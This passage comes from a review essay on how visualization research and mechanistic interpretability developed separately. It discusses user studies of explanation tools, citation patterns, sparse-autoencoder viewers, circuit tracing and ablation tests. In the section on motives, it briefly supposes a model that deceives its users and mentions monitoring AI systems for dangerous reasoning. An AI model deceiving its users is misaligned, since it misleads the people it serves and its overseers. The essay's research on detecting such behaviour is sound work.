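Subramonyam and Hullman accept much of the argument and think it may be too early to expect results that replicate and generalize. But they object when a paper uses a few examples to draw a general conclusion about the value of human knowledge in machine learning. Supporters of the method would probably agree, since Meyer and Dykes, who proposed criteria for rigorous design studies, also want researchers to limit their claims appropriately.

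### Gamut and the reasons for interpreting a model

Researchers can also build a tool, called a design probe, mainly to study the people who use it. Hohman, Head and colleagues developed one such tool, *Gamut* (2019), with machine learning researchers and practitioners to learn how data scientists understand models.

Gamut displays generalized additive models (GAMs), which are far simpler than deep networks. For a yes-or-no prediction with probability $p$, a GAM adds up one contribution from each input feature:

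$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \cdots + f_n(x_n)$$

Here a feature is a column in the data, such as age. Because each function $f_i$ depends on a single feature, a line chart can show it completely, without the distortions of a t-SNE map. According to Microsoft's project page, Gamut links views of how important each feature is, how it contributes across its range, and how the model produced a single prediction.

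Hohman told Georgia Tech (2019) that data scientists had different reasons for interpreting models, and that they adapted explanations to their audience, balancing simplicity against completeness. It is therefore hard to say in general whether a display is interpretable, because a chart that persuades a manager may leave out what an engineer needs to find a fault. The ratings in many user studies are also harder to interpret, since two people can give a tool the same score with different purposes in mind.

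### Data scientists who trusted a faulty model

*Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), by Kaur, Nori and colleagues, tested whether data scientists correctly read the displays of two widely used software packages. One displays generalized additive models (GAMs). The other uses SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the input features, and the researchers applied it to a model made of many small decision trees. Neither model was a deep network, and both used a table of 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

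Kaur and colleagues first interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work. They built examples of these problems into the data and the questions. For instance, they changed the age to 38, the overall average, for 10% of the people who earned more than $50,000. Data scientists often fill in missing values with an average. Here, the change made the model predict unusually high incomes at age 38, which appeared as a spike in the chart.

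Eleven data scientists then explored the data, the model and one of the two packages in a notebook. They got credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion about a problem:

| Problem | Participants who noticed, out of 11 |
| --- | --- |
| The data from 1994 may not suit current predictions | 10 |
| Twenty errors are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Missing ages appear as 38 | 4 |
| Two columns contain the same information about education | 3 |
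| The groups for weekly working hours are arbitrary | 3 |
| One type of employer appears under three names | 1 |

Participants found between two and three of the six problems on average, yet they rated their understanding of the displays at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the spike at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The chart accurately showed a pattern the model had learned, but the participant mistook it for a fact about income. Others trusted the software because it was popular and publicly available.

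The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features seemed the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable and no less willing to deploy the model. Across the groups, about two-thirds considered it ready for use.

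Many participants also didn't know what the charts measured. The researchers asked them to explain the axis that showed each feature's score, and graded the answers:

| Answer | Chart of one prediction | Chart of one feature | Chart of all features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
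| Wrong | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

Many of the wrong answers came from confusing the score with the model's prediction. In a GAM like the one above, a score of 0.7 for age adds 0.7 to the logarithm of the odds, which roughly doubles the odds. That raises a probability of 50% to 67%, but a probability of 5% to just under 10%.

The grading was strict, and a person can use a chart sensibly without being able to define its axis. Survey participants also saw fixed images and couldn't explore the data. Participants in the notebook sessions could, but they missed most of the problems too. Participants with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

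### A comparison with an ordinary notebook

The 2020 study had no group without interpretability software, so it couldn't show whether the displays made people's judgments better or worse. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues added such a group in *Interpretability Gone Bad* (2024). They randomly assigned 119 practitioners to one of five setups, again with the census data, and published their hypotheses before collecting results. Two groups got fixed charts from the GAM and SHAP packages. Two got interactive tools, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard and Google's What-If Tool, which is among the 52 systems in Subramonyam and Hullman's review. The control group got a notebook with a model but no ready-made explanations.

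Each participant answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model:

| Setup | Minutes on the questions | Correct answers | Mental effort (1–7) | Hints opened, out of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notebook only | 19.7 | 59% | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| GAM charts | 3.9 | 44% | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| SHAP charts | 4.6 | 42% | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Explanation Dashboard | 3.3 | 41% | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| What-If Tool | 4.6 | 42% | 4.7 | 3.5 |

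Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so random guessing would score 40% on average. All four groups with interpretability tools scored barely above that. They probably weren't guessing, because the researchers had written some of the wrong options to look plausible. In one question, participants saw a bar chart of the features' contributions and had to work out what the model had predicted. The correct answer required adding up the bars, but participants who looked only at one large negative bar could be drawn to a wrong answer.

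Kaur and colleagues attribute the result to satisficing, or settling for an answer that seems good enough. People quickly saw a plausible answer in the charts and stopped looking. The researchers had expected interactive tools to encourage more careful thought, but people found them tiring and scored no higher than those with fixed charts. The 2020 paper, however, cites Gamut as confirming that interactivity helps data scientists understand models. The quality of the design may explain part of the difference. Gamut was built around a single kind of model with close input from practitioners, whereas participants in the experiment complained of too many colors, words and switches.

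The experiment supports only the conclusion that people who had to look for explanations, or write code to produce them, answered more accurately than people who received them at the start. It doesn't show that people are better off without charts, because the notebook group could get code for feature importance from the hints, and a hint for the question about the bar chart contained the chart itself. The notebook group opened about twice as many hints as the groups with fixed charts. It also spent more than four times as long on the questions as any other group, although the times within that group varied greatly.

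In an exploratory analysis, participants who were more confident in their answers tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.25). This may partly reflect the difference between the groups, since the notebook group was both less confident and more accurate. In the 2020 survey, however, people who were confident that they understood the charts were better at reading values from them. Confidence may be a fair guide to whether someone can read a chart but a poor one to whether they draw the right conclusion from it. This matters for the many VIS4ML papers that rely on users' opinions. For example, the high ratings that 12 students gave ConceptViz don't distinguish between these two abilities.

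### What this means for tools that show deep networks

It is unclear how far the census experiments apply to systems like CNNVis or Summit. Participants spent minutes on a model that someone else had trained, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them. The expert who repaired his network with CNNVis had a problem he cared about and could check the answer by retraining. People in his position have more reason to keep looking when they think they see an easy explanation in a chart.

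But displays of deep networks are also harder to check against common sense. Most people have some idea how age relates to income and could notice that a spike at exactly 38 is odd, but nobody has a similar expectation about a channel in the middle of an image classifier. Sixteen of the papers in the 2023 review used t-SNE, which can produce clusters that aren't in the data, and only two of the 52 seemed to acknowledge the risks of such maps. Misreading therefore seems unlikely to be rarer with these tools, except perhaps among specialists.

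There is good evidence that experts have sometimes improved a deep network after using a visual tool, but very little on how often this happens or whether they would have done as well without the tool. The evidence that these tools lead users to correct beliefs about a network is weaker still, because few researchers have independently checked users' conclusions. The small user studies of newer tools for sparse autoencoder features haven't changed this.

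The study of Transformer Explainer showed that controlled comparisons are possible, but its participants were learning facts that the researchers already knew. With a research tool, often nobody knows the right answer. Kaur and colleagues solved this problem by planting errors in the data. Developers of a tool for image classifiers could do the same by training a network on photos in which every sheep stands on grass, then asking one group of experts to use the tool to find the fault and another to use a notebook.

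## Why the two traditions developed separately

Researchers in visual analytics and mechanistic interpretability mostly published in different places and judged papers by different standards. These differences probably explain much of the separation, but nobody seems to have studied the separation directly. The nearest documented case is a similar split between mechanistic interpretability and natural language processing.

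### What three reference lists show

A paper's references roughly show which research its authors know and consider relevant. The review of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues lists more than 300 references under the letters A to S, and none is a TVCG article or an IEEE VIS paper. CNNVis, LSTMVis, ActiVis, GAN Lab and Summit are missing, though each was at least five years old when the review appeared.

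Visual analytics papers cite mechanistic interpretability work much more than the reverse. The table gives hand counts for the ConceptViz and SAEfarer papers and for articles from *Distill*, an online journal of interactive articles about machine learning.

| Paper | References checked | On mechanistic interpretability | In TVCG | In *Distill* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sharkey and colleagues | Over 300 (A to S) | Not counted | 0 | 8 |
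| Li and colleagues (ConceptViz) | 72 | About 35 | 17 | 1 |
| Kerrigan and colleagues (SAEfarer) | 30 | 15 | 3 | 0 |

Three papers are too few to represent a whole field, and the figures for mechanistic interpretability depend on how one defines it. Differences in subject matter can also explain the imbalance. Mechanistic interpretability researchers made sparse autoencoders (SAEs) popular for studying language models, so anyone who builds a display for SAE features has to cite their work. Someone reviewing methods for finding computations has less need to cite work on displays.

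The review does discuss displays in a short section on interacting with model internals. Sharkey and colleagues write that letting experts visualize and interact with a network's representations would have obvious scientific benefits. They describe this largely as a future possibility, although VIS researchers had been building such tools for nearly a decade. Their examples include a proposed dashboard that would show, during a conversation, which internal features influence a chatbot's answers.

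In another example, Sharkey and colleagues mention that image models can recognize fish by the fingers of the people holding them, citing a 2019 machine learning paper by Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge. Hohman and colleagues reported much the same about tench in their Summit paper that year. The review cites only the machine learning paper, which is reasonable for a passing example, but a reader following the reference would not learn that a visual tool had led other researchers to the same pattern.

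### The similar split with language researchers

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes how mechanistic interpretability and NLP research developed separately. Mechanistic interpretability began with image models, and its researchers published most of their early work on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people worried about AI risk. The success of large language models led many NLP researchers to study how these models work, mostly without knowing about the mechanistic research. Many mechanistic researchers then turned to language models too, so two communities were studying the same kind of network.

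When the mechanistic researchers began to engage with academia, NLP researchers accused them of rediscovering existing NLP methods. The mechanistic researchers replied that their detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight. Differences in terminology made the dispute worse, but according to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, the dispute eventually led the two groups to re-examine and combine their methods. Probing, for example, trains a simple classifier to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. It is older than mechanistic interpretability, but researchers now often call it a mechanistic method.

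Kowalska and Kwaśnicka say that two communities exist, citing *Mechanistic?*, a 2024 paper by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe. Sharkey and colleagues cite the same paper when they say that people use the word "mechanistic" inconsistently and that the name has partly cultural origins. So whether research counts as mechanistic may depend on who did it as well as on the method.

This account partly fits visual analytics, whose researchers also worked in a separate literature with its own vocabulary. In LSTMVis, Strobelt and colleagues described hidden state patterns that a mechanistic interpretability researcher might call features. "Attribution graph" has different meanings in Summit and in later research on language models.

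NLP researchers made claims about how language models work, so mechanistic researchers who made similar claims could be accused of taking credit for old ideas. VIS researchers mainly offered tools, which others could ignore without having to refute them. This may be why no comparable public argument seems to have broken out between VIS and mechanistic researchers. Without one, neither group had much reason to read the other's papers.

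### Publishing for different readers

Place of publication is the best-documented of the possible explanations, although the evidence concerns mechanistic interpretability's split with NLP. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" and found 23 publications from 2024, compared with 960 for "interpretable machine learning". They explain that such databases don't list blog and forum posts, and that many relevant papers don't use the word "mechanistic". A VIS researcher who relied on such a database would have missed much of the field.

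Much mechanistic interpretability research appeared outside TVCG. From A to S, the reference list in Sharkey and colleagues' review includes about 30 posts on LessWrong or its sister site, the Alignment Forum, and no TVCG articles.

A broader search would not necessarily have brought VIS papers into mechanistic reviews. For *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) searched arXiv and Google Scholar, partly to avoid the delays of journal publication. Google Scholar covers TVCG, but they concentrated on transformers and included other architectures only when these were relevant to the method. CNNVis, LSTMVis and Summit all visualize other kinds of network, so they would probably not have qualified even if the search had found them.

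The separation is more likely to come from authors writing for different reviewers than from lack of access alone. LSTMVis was free to try online from 2016, and anyone could read the Alignment Forum posts. But a TVCG reviewer is likely to ask how a new system differs from earlier TVCG systems, while someone who posts on the Alignment Forum is more likely to get questions about other posts there. This is an inference from how the two publication systems work, and no survey of authors seems to have tested it.

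One interactive tool that the review does include fits this explanation. *LM-Debugger* (2022), built by Mor Geva and colleagues for inspecting and intervening in language models, had a similar purpose to many VIS tools. But it appeared at an NLP conference, and both that literature and Geva, a co-author of the review, were much closer to mechanistic interpretability.

### Building a system or explaining a model

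The two traditions also differ in what counts as a contribution. Li and colleagues list three for ConceptViz: a workflow, a system that carries it out, and an evaluation. None of these is a fact about Gemma 2 2B, and although the paper reports that a "plant" feature also responded to a factory, it presents this discovery as evidence that the system is useful.

In a mechanistic paper, the same discovery would more likely start an investigation of the feature. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior or achieve some other practical goal. By that definition, a new display contributes to understanding only if someone can use what they learn from it.

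Because of these expectations, researchers in the two fields cite papers for different reasons. A VIS researcher designing a better map of features needs to know about earlier maps, regardless of what people found with them. A mechanistic researcher studying how a model handles the word "plant" needs to know what others have found about related features, using any software.

Mechanistic interpretability researchers have built many tools. Sawant and Krejčí describe TransformerLens, an open-source library originally developed by Neel Nanda, as a key practical tool for experiments on language models. It lets researchers save, change, remove or replace activations while a model runs. This is harder with ordinary machine learning software, which is designed mainly for training. Kerrigan and colleagues name two visual tools, Callum McDougall's SAE Visualizer and Decode Research's SAEDashboard,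 both based on a display in a 2023 paper by Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic.

Both fields build tools and make discoveries, but they differ in what their researchers write papers about. Mechanistic researchers often release a tool as code, or publish it alongside a finding, without a paper that justifies each view and tests it with users. A VIS researcher looking for earlier systems could easily overlook such a tool, or not know how to compare it with one that has a published design.

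This may have contributed to a disagreement about which tool came first. Li and colleagues call ConceptViz the first system to visualize SAE features from language models in a way that lets users search from concepts to features and back, and test them on their own prompts. Kerrigan and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, the first visualization tool for ranking and exploring SAE features was developed by Bricken and colleagues, two years before ConceptViz. Both claims can be true only if Li and colleagues are referring to ConceptViz's particular combination of functions.

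### What counts as evidence

VIS papers mostly rely on case studies and users' opinions, while mechanistic interpretability researchers are expected to test hypotheses by intervening on the network. They could therefore find little to use in the Summit paper, which reports no interventions.

Research on attention shows how this could have kept the fields apart. A transformer uses attention to move information between words, and the strength of attention between each pair of words is easy to draw. Li and colleagues write that visualization research shifted toward attention when transformers became popular, and they cite several tools for visualizing it. But they note that researchers disagree about whether attention is a reliable explanation. Sawant and Krejčí call attention displays only a partial explanation, because the displays show where information may be going but not what it is or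 whether the model's answer depends on it. If most mechanistic researchers took this view, much of VIS research on transformers would have seemed inconclusive to them.

In practice, the standards overlap more than this suggests. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka divide mechanistic methods into those based on intervention and those based on observation. Many VIS tools would fit in the second group, which includes visualizing weights, activations and gradients. Sharkey and colleagues report criticism that interpretability researchers have judged their own tools too leniently and failed to compare them with methods that don't look inside the model. VIS evaluations have drawn similar criticism for lacking a comparison with an ordinary notebook.

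Stricter standards of evidence would also be a better reason to doubt a VIS paper's conclusions than to ignore its designs. A mechanistic researcher could adopt the phrase search from LSTMVis and then test the cells by ablation, without accepting Strobelt and colleagues' conclusions about noun phrases. The difference in standards is well documented, but its role in the separation is an inference, and it can explain only part of the separation.

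### Users and motives

ActiVis was for Facebook's engineers, and GAN Lab was for people learning about GANs. Many mechanistic interpretability tools, by contrast, are for the researchers who make them. A researcher who can program may not need a finished interface, because she can write a new plot for each new question. This could explain why mechanistic interpretability researchers didn't ask VIS researchers for help.

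This seems a weak explanation for the whole separation, though. CNNVis was for deep learning experts, and ConceptViz is for people who study language models, so VIS researchers have long built tools for the kind of person who does mechanistic interpretability. Sharkey and colleagues want interactive tools for auditors looking for bias and safety problems, and for ordinary users deciding how far to trust a chatbot. SAEfarer runs inside a Jupyter notebook, a programming environment that mixes code with its results, so its users can use both an interface and their own code.

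The two traditions differ more clearly in their motives. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe the primary goal of mechanistic interpretability as improving AI safety and trust. The list of goals in the review by Sharkey and colleagues begins with monitoring AI systems for signs of thinking related to dangerous behavior. Apollo Research, which works on AI safety, led the review and prepared it on behalf of the funder Schmidt Sciences. Two of SAEfarer's three authors work at Capital One, a bank, and the paper's example is a news classifier.

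These aims lead to different questions. Someone whose news classifier confuses business with technology wants to find the affected articles, and may be able to fix the problem by correcting some labels. Someone who worries that a model might deceive its users may have no examples of the failure to examine yet, so they have more reason to study how the model computes its answers in general.

But a shared motive might not have kept the fields together. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka write that the mechanistic and NLP communities shared the goal of AI safety, and these communities still grew apart. Their claim of a shared goal seems too strong, since much NLP research studied whether networks represent grammar, which interests linguists whether or not the model is dangerous. The review also lists scientific goals, such as learning new facts about the world from what a model has learned. Concern about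 AI safety probably mattered mainly because it brought people to the same forums, where they read and answered one another's research. None of these sources tests that directly.

### They once studied the same network

Differences between the models they studied can't explain how the two traditions began to separate, because both studied InceptionV1. In 2019, Hohman and colleagues used Summit to draw the network's channels. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues published a survey of its early layers in *Distill*, along with an article that introduced the idea of circuits. Both groups wanted to know how simple detectors combine into complex ones, and both showed each channel as a synthetic image.

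Mechanistic researchers then moved to transformers. Anthropic's researchers published a mathematical framework for transformer circuits in 2021, while Xing and colleagues found that language models were still rare in VIS papers between 2019 and 2021 and became dominant afterward. VIS research therefore made the shift perhaps a year or two later. The move to transformers may have made older VIS systems easier to overlook, because a researcher studying a language model has little immediate use for a diagram of a convolutional network. Sharkey and colleagues warn that mechanistic interpretability, their own field, may similarly miss what other networks could reveal, because the overwhelming majority of its research now concerns transformers.

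### *Distill* and the people who worked in both fields

Some of the same people worked in both traditions, which is the strongest evidence that the two were not completely separate. *Distill*, which began in 2017, put interactive graphics at the center of its articles. Shan Carter, one of its founding editors, had made interactive graphics at *The New York Times*. He co-wrote seven of the eight *Distill* works listed from A to S in Sharkey and colleagues' bibliography, including the introduction to circuits. He later co-wrote the 2023 paper by Bricken and colleagues, which Kerrigan and colleagues call particularly influential on SAEfarer.

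Visualization was therefore part of mechanistic interpretability from early on, but it came through *Distill* instead of IEEE VIS. This may have helped keep the two fields separate, because a team that included someone with Carter's skills could design its own displays and had less need to search TVCG for them. *Distill* stopped publishing regularly in 2021, which removed a journal where people from both fields might have met. By then, Anthropic's interpretability researchers were starting to publish interactive articles on their own website.

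Some influence also went from this group to VIS researchers. Hohman and colleagues made Summit's synthetic images with Lucid, a library from the same researchers as *Distill*'s 2017 article on feature visualization. IEEE VIS has also hosted VISxAI, a workshop on visualization for explaining AI, since 2018. The workshop invites interactive articles, which *Distill* had helped to popularize, so the two communities shared a format even when they didn't cite each other's systems.

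Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, who worked on GAN Lab, moved further into interpretability research. In 2018 they co-wrote a paper on TCAV, a method that finds the direction of a chosen concept in a network's activations and measures how the concept relates to the network's predictions. VIS researchers later based ConceptExplainer, a system published in TVCG, partly on this method. Wattenberg also co-wrote the influential paper *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

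Both continued to do visualization research. With four colleagues, they published AttentionViz, a system for viewing attention across many inputs, in TVCG. Five of the six authors also worked on the proposed chatbot dashboard. Sharkey and colleagues discuss that dashboard in their section on interacting with models, so at least one idea from these visualization researchers reached the mechanistic literature.

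Hendrik Strobelt and Hanspeter Pfister, two of the four people who wrote LSTMVis, also contributed to mechanistic interpretability. Strobelt co-wrote a 2020 paper on the role of individual units in image networks. Pfister worked with Viégas and Wattenberg on a study of what a network learns about the board game Othello from lists of moves, and on a method for getting more truthful answers from a language model by changing its activations. Sharkey and colleagues cite all three papers but not LSTMVis.

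The missing TVCG references are therefore unlikely to be due to simple ignorance. Wattenberg is one of the review's roughly 30 authors and certainly knew the VIS literature. With so many coauthors, he may have had little influence over the reference list, or he may have thought the VIS systems didn't belong there. People who worked in both fields seem to have adapted each paper to its audience, presenting systems to VIS readers and findings to machine learning readers. If so, they could bring ideas from one field to the other without leading either group to read the other's journals.

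### Meeting again over sparse autoencoders

SAEs have brought the fields closer because they produce more features than anyone can inspect individually, a problem that suits visualization researchers. The papers on ConceptViz and SAEfarer both list "mechanistic interpretability" and "visual analytics" as keywords.

ConceptViz also adopts some of mechanistic interpretability's approach to evidence. Li and colleagues justify its steering view by noting that a correlation between a feature and a concept doesn't prove that the feature represents the concept. Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in SAEfarer's rankings. Earlier VIS papers, such as the Summit paper, were often less careful to distinguish correlation from representation.

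Workshops have also helped connect the two traditions. The machine learning conferences ICML and NeurIPS held workshops on mechanistic interpretability in 2024 and 2025, respectively. Yan and colleagues presented SAE Semantic Explorer at the NeurIPS workshop, and Kerrigan and colleagues cite it alongside TVCG papers. A visualization paper can now appear at a mechanistic interpretability workshop and still reach VIS researchers.

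Most of this movement has come from visualization researchers, who have adopted a mechanistic method and presented their work to its users. It also centers on SAEs, so the contact could weaken if mechanistic researchers lose interest in them. A better sign of lasting convergence would be mechanistic researchers using VIS systems in their own studies. There has been little time for such studies to appear, since ConceptViz reached IEEE VIS only in November 2025.

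## What each tradition could borrow from the other

Researchers in the two traditions use the term "attribution graph" for different things. Hohman and colleagues used it for Summit's diagram of the channels that respond most strongly to one class of photos, such as tench. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use it for a diagram of how a language model arrived at one word. Summit's graph summarizes all the training photos in a class, while each graph in *Circuit Tracing* covers only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by changing the network, which Hohman and colleagues didn't do.

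### How circuit tracing works

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which processes the information at each word separately. Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, train a substitute for the feed-forward parts called a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict what a feed-forward part will output instead of reconstructing the activations it receives. A feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one:

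$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ lists the feature strengths at layer $\ell'$, $W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}$ is a table of learned weights, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ approximates the output of the feed-forward part at layer $\ell$.

Ameisen and colleagues studied a small 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chatbot model, using up to 10 million features for the first and up to 30 million for the second. With the substitute in place, the 18-layer model produced its original next token on only about half of the test prompts. So for each prompt they study, they add the missing error back and hold attention fixed at its values from the original run. The outputs then match the original model's exactly, though the substitute may still reach them by different steps.

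With attention fixed, each feature's effect on a later one is a simple product. The link from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is the activation of $s$ times the weight between them:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

If two features with activations of 2 and 1 feed a third through weights of 3 and −4, the links have values of 6 and −4, and the third feature receives a total of 2.

In one example, the 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", at 65% probability. The graph has two main paths. One leads from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote the names of sports in general. The other leads from "Michael Jordan" to features about basketball, which raise the score for "basketball" and lower the score for "football". To test this, the team suppressed the "sport" features and the "Michael Jordan" features in turn. Each change had a large effect on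 the score for "basketball" and a smaller effect on the other group of features, as expected from parallel paths.

| | Summit (2019) | Circuit tracing (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network | An image classifier | Two language models |
| What one graph covers | All training photos in a class | One output token on one prompt |
| Nodes | Channels | Active features, input tokens, errors and output tokens |
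| Size of a link | Number of photos on which it was among the five strongest | Contribution on that prompt |
| Sign of a link | Always positive | Positive or negative |
| How nodes make the cut | Personalized PageRank | Influence on the output |
| Test by intervention | None reported | Suppressing or strengthening features |

The sign matters because some features work by suppressing others. Summit tends to drop such links, while circuit tracing shows them as negative. But circuit tracing graphs include only active features, so they leave out any feature that is completely suppressed. In the sheep example, the graph for the beach photo would omit the pasture channel and the link from sand that turned it off. Ameisen and colleagues encountered this problem with "can't answer" features, which the model suppresses when it recognizes a name. A graph of a successful answer omits these features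 by default, although their suppression is part of the explanation.

Both methods have to shrink a huge graph, and their calculations are more alike than they look. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every link and scale the links into each node so that they add up to 1. If $N$ is the resulting table, the total influence along paths of every length is

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

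where $I$ is the identity matrix. Personalized PageRank also adds up paths of every length, though it gives longer ones less weight. The main difference is where the importance comes from. Summit gives every channel a share according to how often it is strongly active, so a channel that responds to the frame of the image can rank highly without affecting the label. In circuit tracing, a feature ranks highly only if its paths to the output are strong.

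With the default settings, this pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and about 20% of the behavior the graph explains. A pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. It also doesn't show why the model attended to particular words. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and the model later completes "Aunt" with "Sally", the graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier mention, but not why the model attended to that mention.

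The shared name isn't evidence that Summit influenced circuit tracing. Ameisen and colleagues say the core logic of their graphs is essentially the same as in earlier work by Jacob Dunefsky and colleagues. There is better evidence that interpretability research influenced Summit, since Hohman and colleagues name *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a 2018 article in *Distill*, among the inspirations for Summit's graph. Chris Olah and Shan Carter, who co-wrote that article, later worked on *Circuit Tracing*.

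### Interventions and controls for visual analytics

VIS researchers can now add interventions without building everything themselves. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents an open library for circuit tracing, which people can also use through Neuronpedia without programming. According to its page on the Python software directory PyPI, the library computes a graph, displays it in a browser, and lets users set features to any value and see how the output changes. ConceptViz already lets users steer features, so the larger gap in VIS papers is in experimental controls.

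An example in *InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) shows why controls matter. This visual interface displays the token each layer of a language model seems to favor, and lets users replace a layer's activations with those for another token. Asked to write 13843234 in reverse, a model answered 43234381, swapping the 8 and the 3 near the end. The display showed an 8 in a late layer, so Brunello and colleagues suspected that the model had computed the right digit but failed to carry it through to the output. When they inserted an 8 before the mistake, the model produced the right eight digits, followed by an extra 3.

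This fits their explanation, but inserting an 8 close to the output might produce an 8 no matter what caused the mistake. A simple control would be to insert a 5 in the same place. If the model then wrote a 5 just as readily, the experiment would show that this layer can determine the digit, but not that the model had lost an 8.

VIS researchers could also adopt measures of faithfulness, which estimate how much of a model's behavior a circuit reproduces without the rest of the network. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer several in a library called CircuitKIT. A common test uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Researchers measure how strongly the model prefers the right name on this sentence ($y_{clean}$),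 on an altered version ($y_{corrupt}$), and on the original when only the circuit $C$ works normally ($y_{circuit}$):

$$F(C) = \frac{y_{circuit} - y_{corrupt}}{y_{clean} - y_{corrupt}}$$

If the three values are 4, 0 and 3, the circuit's score is 0.75.

Results from CircuitKIT show that one such score can mislead. A circuit in GPT-2 Small scored 1.00 when the rest of the network received activations from the altered sentence, but only 0.22 when Seth and colleagues set those activations to zero. A circuit in Gemma 2 2B also scored 1.00 on the first test, but it did only 1.2 times as well as random parts of the network of the same size. A circuit in Llama 3.2 1B did 7.2 times as well. A display that reported only the perfect score would make the Gemma and Llama circuits look equally convincing.

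### Testing the tench account

An ablation test with two comparisons could show whether Hohman and colleagues were right that InceptionV1 uses people detectors to recognize tench.

The experimenter would first list the channels for fingers, hands and people in Summit's graph, so that she couldn't choose them after seeing the results. She would then collect 50 photos of tench with people and 50 without, none from the training data. On each photo, she would replace the activations of the people channels with their averages over photos that show neither people nor fish, and record how far the network's score for "tench" falls. This is a gentler change than setting the activations to zero, but she should repeat the test with zeros in case the result depends on the method.

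Removing any active channels might lower the score, so she would repeat the test with 200 random sets of channels. Each set would have the same number of channels per layer as the people channels and similar average activations on the photos with people. Some sets would include fish detectors by chance, which makes the comparison strict.

These invented numbers show four possible outcomes, as average falls in the score for "tench":

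| What the result would suggest | With people: people channels | With people: random channels | Without people: people channels | Without people: random channels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The network uses people to recognize tench | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| The people channels are active but matter little | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| The channels matter, but not because they detect people | 4.0 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
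| Removing any equally active channels does similar damage | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |

Only the top row supports the account. In that row, the people channels matter 3.5 points more than random channels on photos with people and 0.2 points less on photos without them, a difference of 3.7. The same calculation gives 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 in the other rows. Three of the four rows show a fall of 4.0 on photos with people, so that fall alone is weak evidence for the account. In the third row, for instance, the supposed finger detectors might also respond to the fish's skin.

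A small fall wouldn't rule out the account, since channels missing from Summit's graph might also detect people and make up for the loss. The experimenter could check this by ablating a larger group of channels. Photos without people may also differ in other ways, such as more often showing the tench underwater, so it would help to repeat the test on photos with the people edited out.

Researchers should also distinguish a change in the score from a change in the label. A classifier in an earlier study recognized nearly every tench shown in a net, so the network may not need to detect people in an image to choose the right label. The score could fall by 4.0 while "tench" remained the top answer. That would support the weaker claim that people count as evidence for tench, but not the Summit paper's claim that the prediction is "dependent on" them.

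Hohman and colleagues also described a route in which people detectors feed a later channel for hands holding fish. An experimenter could test this route by ablating the earlier channels while holding the later one at its original value. If the fall shrank from 4.0 to 1.0, about three quarters of the effect would pass through the hands channel.

The test runs the network about 20,000 times, which is less than 2% of the number of photos (1.2 million) that Summit processed to draw its graphs. Summit could put a button for the test next to a selected group of channels.

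### Summaries and comparisons for mechanistic interpretability

A graph of one prompt can't show whether the model works the same way on others. Ameisen and colleagues ran into this problem when looking for a feature that makes Claude 3.5 Haiku say "during". They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with that word and found no feature active on all twelve. The transcoder had apparently split one general feature into several narrow ones.

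They also tried to find connections that hold across prompts by weighting each link by how often its two features are active together. This removed many meaningless links, but it handles inhibition poorly. If one feature always silences another, the two are never active together, so the link between them gets no weight.

Summit's counting method would be a simple alternative. Researchers could make graphs for a hundred related prompts and count how many contain each link. They would have to group similar features first. Otherwise, if three prompts use three different "during" features, each link would have a count of 1. Ameisen and colleagues already group features by hand within a prompt, and write that no automatic method they tried covered every case. NeuroCartography's groups of similar channels might be a useful starting point. Researchers should also count positive and negative links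 separately, as CNNVis did with weights.

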